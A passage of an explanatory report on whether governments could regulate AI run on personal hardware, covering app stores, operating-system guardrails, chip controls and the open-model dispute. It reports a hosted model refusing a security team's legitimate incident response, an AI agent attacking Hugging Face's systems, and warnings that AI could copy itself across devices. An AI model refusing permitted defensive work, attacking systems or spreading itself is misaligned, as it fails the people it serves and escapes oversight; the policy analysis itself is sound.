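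Owning Hugging Face would give NVIDIA influence over several of the steps between a developer and a home PC. NVIDIA already designs the most popular gaming cards for AI. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, the software library most developers use to release their models, and the core team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February. In *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026), Eric Hartford, who makes the open-weight model Dolphin, calls Transformers "the gatekeeper for model releases". He expects the library to favour NVIDIA's hardware under NVIDIA's ownership. Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need NVIDIA chips to use it.

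The effect on safety could be good or bad. Huang lists safety among the things NVIDIA could help improve, and NVIDIA can afford more moderators. It also needs the US government's permission to export its best chips, so officials would have informal leverage over the hub's owner. But Forlini describes open-weight models as a future source of revenue for NVIDIA, because its biggest customers are designing their own chips. If NVIDIA profits when people run open models, it would have little reason to restrict them beyond what the law and its reputation require.

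If NVIDIA became much stricter, uploaders could move to other hubs, so the purchase would affect casual users of the best-known site more than determined users, who could look elsewhere.

### What did app stores achieve against "nudify" apps?

Apple and Google review every app in their stores, and both prohibit apps that undress people in photos. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, reported 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could do this. The apps had more than 700 million downloads in total, though many were general image editors or face-swapping apps with other uses. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the watchdog and journalists contacted it, and Google suspended several.

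As at Hugging Face, outsiders found what the company's own reviewers had missed. Review is difficult partly because an app can look harmless at that stage. A developer can describe it as a photo editor and leave out a feature's real purpose, or change what the app's server does after Apple or Google has approved it.

Removing an app from a store makes it harder to find and cuts off payments through the store, but the same service can continue as a website. Between December 2025 and March 2026, links on YouTube and X, which app stores do not control, sent more than 5.7 million users to nudification tools, according to research summarized in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026).

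Stores have even less control over apps that run models locally. PocketPal AI, for example, lets phone users download models from Hugging Face. Reviewers can examine the app, but the user chooses the model later. Apple or Google could require such apps to offer only approved models. This would affect most iPhone owners but not PC users, who can install programs from any website.

Users can also avoid the store by sideloading, which means installing an app from somewhere else. Android has long allowed this. Apple resisted until the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, forced it to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU from March 2024. Apple still checks apps from those stores for malware and fraud, but it can no longer reject them for their content. When a rival store began offering a pornography app to European iPhone users in February 2025, Apple objected publicly but had to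 allow it.

Lawmakers wanted to stop Apple and Google from using their stores to favor their own businesses, and weaker control over content is a side effect. But in 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would start to block apps from developers who hadn't verified their identity, though it later promised experienced users a way around the block. Identity checks could discourage people from selling nudification apps, but they are less useful against a free program that anyone can compile from public code.

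### Guardrails on built-in models

Apple, Google and Microsoft now include small language models in their operating systems that other companies' apps can use. Apple's software checks both the request and the answer, and returns an error if it finds either unsafe. Google's system for running Gemini Nano on Android phones also includes safety features. Microsoft filters several kinds of harmful content but lets app developers adjust how strict the filters are.

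These guardrails apply only to the companies' own models. They don't cover an app that brings its own model or a PC running llama.cpp, so someone can avoid them by deliberately installing an uncensored model. They are still worthwhile, because most people will use whatever their phone offers, and a teenager who asks the built-in assistant for something harmful will probably get a refusal.

An operating system could do much more. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026), written by two Google employees, notes that a malicious operating system maker could read the user's files, watch the computer's memory and send out a hostile update. A well-meaning maker has the same technical abilities and could, for example, look for known uncensored models on the disk or inspect what people type into a local runner.

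But the same abilities make this the most intrusive place to put a gatekeeper. Chung and Badhe audited how Apple, Google and Microsoft document the privacy of their built-in AI. All four systems reached only level 1 out of 3 ("nominal") for limiting the data that a feature can use and for keeping information from different contexts apart. The audit relied on public documents, so the actual protections may be better. Still, companies that haven't fully shown how they limit their own assistants would struggle to persuade people to let them inspect everyone else's software.

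A hobbyist could also avoid checks built into an operating system by installing Linux, which is free and whose code anyone can change. Most AI software already runs on it.

### Could the system pass on a user's age?

California's AB 1043, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives operating systems a narrower role. The person who sets up a device must enter the user's age or date of birth. The operating system then sends apps the user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. App developers must request this information and can't later claim they didn't know a user was a child.

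The law doesn't require proof of age, so a teenager who sets up their own device can claim to be an adult. This makes the law easy to evade, but it also means nobody has to show Apple or Microsoft an identity document. The law will work best on phones and tablets that parents set up.

A user's age is irrelevant to most of the dangers of local models, since fraudsters and spies are mostly adults. Sexual deepfakes are an exception, as the arrests of teenagers in South Korea showed. If image editors had used the age signal to switch off certain features for minors, some of those teenagers might never have started. But a website or a program downloaded from a public code library might not request the signal, so the law would do little to stop a teenager who knows how to find one.

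### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple has already tried to make personal devices check for illegal material. In August 2021, it announced that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to iCloud, its storage service. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the images and report the account. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

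Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand additions to the list, such as political images. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's code and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said such scanning would create new opportunities for data thieves and could lead to demands for broader surveillance.

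The plan would have done little about images that people generate at home, because a newly generated image wouldn't be on any list to match against. Offenders could also have avoided the scan by switching off iCloud Photos.

To catch new images, the phone would need an AI classifier to judge every picture, and even a very accurate one would make an enormous number of mistakes. Suppose that a billion phones hold 2,000 photos each and the classifier wrongly flags one innocent photo in 10,000:

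10⁹ × 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 200 million false alarms.

Apple does use a classifier in its Communication Safety feature, which blurs nude pictures that children receive or are about to send, and warns the child without reporting anything to Apple. A mistake briefly confuses the child, whereas one in a reporting system could lead the police to investigate an innocent family.

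## What would it take to bring personal hardware into scope, and what would it cost?

Bringing personal hardware into scope would require redesigned chips, registers of owners, or both. No government has built either for home machines. The proposed measures would do more to prevent training than to stop someone from running a downloaded model. Even MIRI, which wrote the strictest draft treaty, wants to avoid monitoring home computers and would restrict AI research instead.

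### Why a fixed limit would have to fall

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer calculations, and therefore fewer chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the number of calculations needed falls by a factor of three each year. A limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall at the same rate to keep preventing the same systems from being trained.

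MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to about 38 RTX 5090s. If it fell threefold each year, it would reach a single gaming card after:

log 38 ÷ log 3 ≈ 3.3 years.

That is the slow case. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, the highest from MIRI's own analysis. At a factor of 60, the limit would reach one card in less than 11 months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

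These figures don't predict when a gaming card could train a dangerous model. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so MIRI set its limit low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the thresholds should still exclude most household use. The summary would let a technical body lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, and that body's director could make an emergency change for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* would also let an international agency lower its limit to compensate for better algorithms.

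In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope to exempt consumer computers unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute. In either case, governments might limit sales of PCs and gaming cards and require monitoring of some of them. The paper gives this measure its lowest rating for technological readiness, meaning that not even a working prototype exists.

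Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". Barnett, also at MIRI, thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, far fewer than own a gaming card. They admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, and theirs would involve tracking and interviewing researchers. But limits on hardware may not be enough to slow the research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the improvement of algorithms.

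A research ban wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded. Barnett proposes preventing anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because stopping people from running a small one on unmonitored machines could be "effectively impossible". He counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe, so training it to refuse harmful requests wouldn't make it safe. As of August, he didn't think any existing system was dangerous in this sense. By MIRI's standard, then, downloaded models don't yet justify monitoring home PCs.

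Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, also leaves home machines alone at first. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains that the plan would regulate chip factories, large buyers and data centers. The essay estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The plan would act on consumer hardware only if production were heading for about twice today's level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments could then make manufacturers trade a limited number of permits or redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, though the redesigned chips might still run finished models.

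### What could governments require?

The table shows how far each measure has got and which devices it would affect.

| Measure | What exists | Devices it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Register of buyers | Customer checks for some exported AI chips | Large-memory desktops at a 100 GB limit; high-end gaming PCs and many laptops at 24 GB |
| Limits or meters inside chips | Designs, but no working prototypes | Tens of millions of new gaming cards a year, but no old ones |
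| Location checks | Software methods that could run on H100s | Exported high-end gaming cards under the 2025 text of the Chip Security Act; far more if applied at home |
| Cap on memory | A suggestion for unmonitored clusters | Same as the register, depending on the limit |
| Cap on links between machines | Proposals only | The few home users who link several machines |

A register would work somewhat like the US rules on addictive medicines, under which pharmacies record each sale in a state database. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a registry of advanced AI chips feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made chips of that generation in 2023. Registering home machines would be much harder because they have many more buyers.

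People could also get around a register based on memory. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the US think tank IAPS, cites news reports of Chinese workshops that fit gaming cards with extra memory. Someone could add memory after registering a card, buy a second-hand machine, or put several small cards in one PC. A register would show only who owned a machine, not which AI model it ran.

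Barnett suggests a stronger measure for AI chips, limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent cloud computing instead. If a government applied this to large-memory desktops, many people would have to use a provider that can check accounts and keep logs. That would restore some safeguards that local use removes, but it wouldn't affect machines people already own.

Limits could also be built into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with thousands of small security blocks that stop the chip unless it keeps receiving a valid licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that goes in or out of the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt counters that H100s already have, but these were designed for debugging,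 and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

The paper cites an estimate that a full system would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began now, the system would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. If MIRI's limit also started falling now, it would reach a single gaming card by early 2030, even in the slow case.

Counting calculations also wouldn't reveal much about home use. A 1,000-word answer from a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could do in less than half a second at its peak 16-bit rate. An evening of gaming probably takes thousands of times as many calculations. To tell harmful from harmless use, a chip or its software would have to examine the prompts, which would be far more intrusive.

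A location check sends a challenge to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is close by:

300,000 km per second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2 = 150 km.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could help catch chips smuggled to another country. It is less precise over a home connection, because each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 km of uncertainty. It also does not show what the chip is doing. Barnett wants AI chips to stop working unless they can prove where they are, but a gaming PC with that feature would fail whenever its owner lost internet access.

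Barnett also suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to make pooled training harder. The cap would have to be very low to affect today's best small models, since a 24 GB MacBook Air can run Qwen4-35B-A3B. A higher cap would affect fewer people, but owners could get around it by compressing the model or linking machines.

To prevent linking, the US government once asked for comments on limiting chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group. *Keep the Future Human* describes a similar feature, a list of the other chips that each chip may connect to. A speed limit would obstruct training much more than inference. Suppose a model is split between two desktops, and one sends the other 6,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token:

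12,000 bytes ÷ 1 billion bytes per second = 12 microseconds.

At 15 tokens per second, the delay would be too small to notice. A strict list of permitted chips could prevent the connection, but someone with one large desktop wouldn't need a connection.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to stop people from using gaming cards for one kind of work. In early 2021, miners were buying the cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by doing a particular calculation. NVIDIA gave its new RTX 3060 a limiter that detected this calculation and slowed it. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, the card's mining speed fell from 40–45 million attempts per second to 20–25 million. NVIDIA said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

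NVIDIA itself caused the first failure within weeks. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that the company had released a test driver with internal code that switched the limiter off. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* adds that reports of a successful workaround had appeared a week earlier.

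NVIDIA extended the limiter to other cards and kept trying to block workarounds. It took about a year for someone to defeat the limiter completely, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. NVIDIA dropped it in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum stopped relying on mining (PC Gamer, *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*). KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reports that the new driver unlocked every limited card.

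The limiter lasted 20 months in favorable conditions. One company controlled the chip, firmware and driver, and it wanted the limit to work. The limiter also had to recognize only a few mining calculations, whereas AI models vary widely and some games use them to improve their graphics. Halving a miner's speed reduced their income, but a person who runs a model at home to write scam emails would only have to wait twice as long.

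A better design might last longer. Manufacturers can build secret keys into a chip so that it accepts only approved firmware, as NVIDIA does with the H100. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's system for protecting data inside a processor, and that protections suited to data centers may not work on smaller devices. At home, the person trying to defeat the protection may own the machine and have years to do it.

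### Who would pay?

The most intrusive measures would invade people's privacy. Alexander argues that regulating chip factories and data centers wouldn't create a surveillance state, any more than regulating the sedative Xanax has. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from an average level of regulation into the most heavily regulated 5 percent of industries. He also admits that drug rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But his comparison doesn't extend well to monitoring home PCs, because a monitor inside a computer would keep operating for as long as someone used it, while a pharmacy records a sale only once.

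Alexander adds that people already accept monitoring on hosted services. After a mass shooting in Canada in February, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had considered reporting the killer to the police months earlier because of violent posts on ChatGPT. The company had banned the account but did not contact the police. The case shows both the value and the limits of monitoring, and why some people want to run a model at home, where no company reads what they write.

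A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected to any chip that controls what people do on their own computers, and buys AMD cards partly because of NVIDIA's mining limiter. The commenter would accept controls only on hardware too powerful for home use, and only if the limit weren't fixed, since ordinary machines would eventually exceed a fixed limit. So the commenter wants the limit to rise as home computers improve, while MIRI's argument requires it to fall.

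Building limits into new chips wouldn't change the cards people already own, such as the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 that can run a model released this week. A government could order a software update, but Scher and colleagues note that owners of AI chips could choose not to install one, and gamers could do the same. Buying back ten million old cards at $1,000 each would cost $10 billion, and the people most determined to misuse a card would be the least likely to sell it.

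Buyers could also turn to other suppliers. A US law would bind AMD as well as NVIDIA, so the most likely alternatives would be foreign chips and unrestricted second-hand cards. IAPS, which wrote its report before GPT-5 came out, expected Chinese AI chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that many governments would refuse chips that another country could switch off remotely. NVIDIA and AMD both rely on TSMC to make their most advanced chips. This reliance would slow the shift to other suppliers but might also encourage China to build more factories.

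IAPS estimated that Chinese buyers could stockpile hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. It still advised the US government to keep treating gaming cards differently from data-center chips for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't exploit. Even a large stockpile would add little to the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. A million RTX 5090s would equal about 420,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of the total.

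Restrictions on home machines could also give a few AI companies more power, because people who couldn't run a model themselves would have to rent one. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the alternative is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a reason to limit the largest AI projects, but not to make home users depend on the same companies.

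Plan A tries to spread power in another way. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but require developers to publish their research, so that others with enough computing power could build comparable models. Plan A forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish.

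### When a hosted model refused to help

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked its systems with tens of thousands of automated actions. The agent got in through the software that processes data on the site and reached some internal datasets and credentials. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security team first asked a leading US company's model for help. The model's guardrails blocked the work because, as Hugging Face put it, such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

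The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems and used it to analyze more than 17,000 log entries the attacker had left. Hugging Face removed the intruder and fixed the flaw, but didn't know at the time which model had powered the attack. By October, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* had attributed the attack to OpenAI agents.

The case is good evidence that defenders can benefit from a model that nobody else can restrict. It is weaker evidence against controls on home hardware, because Hugging Face is a company with its own computing infrastructure and could have complied with a rule on personal machines. A ban on open-weight models would have affected it more. But an independent security researcher with a 512 GB Mac Studio could do similar work at home, and a cap on memory would directly affect them.

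### The dispute over open models

The hardware question is part of a wider argument about whether developers should publish powerful models. If they stopped, the models people can run at home would gradually fall further behind the frontier, even without any rule on home hardware.

Jensen Huang wants more American open models, which would be good for NVIDIA's business, especially if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued on X that restricting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely only makes the country less competitive. Anthropic could reply that the danger doesn't depend on where a model is made, and that an American open model couldn't be withdrawn after release either.

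Dario Amodei of Anthropic favors more caution, because no provider can screen requests to a downloaded copy of a model. Anthropic warns that AI systems may soon be able to copy themselves across ordinary devices, perhaps even smart TVs. Restrictions on free competitors would also help Anthropic's business. Critics can point to Hugging Face, whose staff were refused help they needed during an attack. Closed-model companies could reduce this problem by approving incident responders in advance, though defenders would still depend on a company's permission.

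Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, rejects that dependence. He argues that attackers ignore guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same abilities. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Other supporters compare open models to Linux, whose large community finds and fixes flaws, but an attacker gains nothing from fixing a model's safeguards and can keep using the old copy.

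Toner and others who would rather prepare for capable models than restrict them have fewer obvious commercial backers, although security companies would benefit from the spending. Scher and colleagues object that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker, and that defenders may fall behind even where they could eventually win. But preparation would still help against a model already on someone's computer, which neither a research ban nor a new chip could remove.
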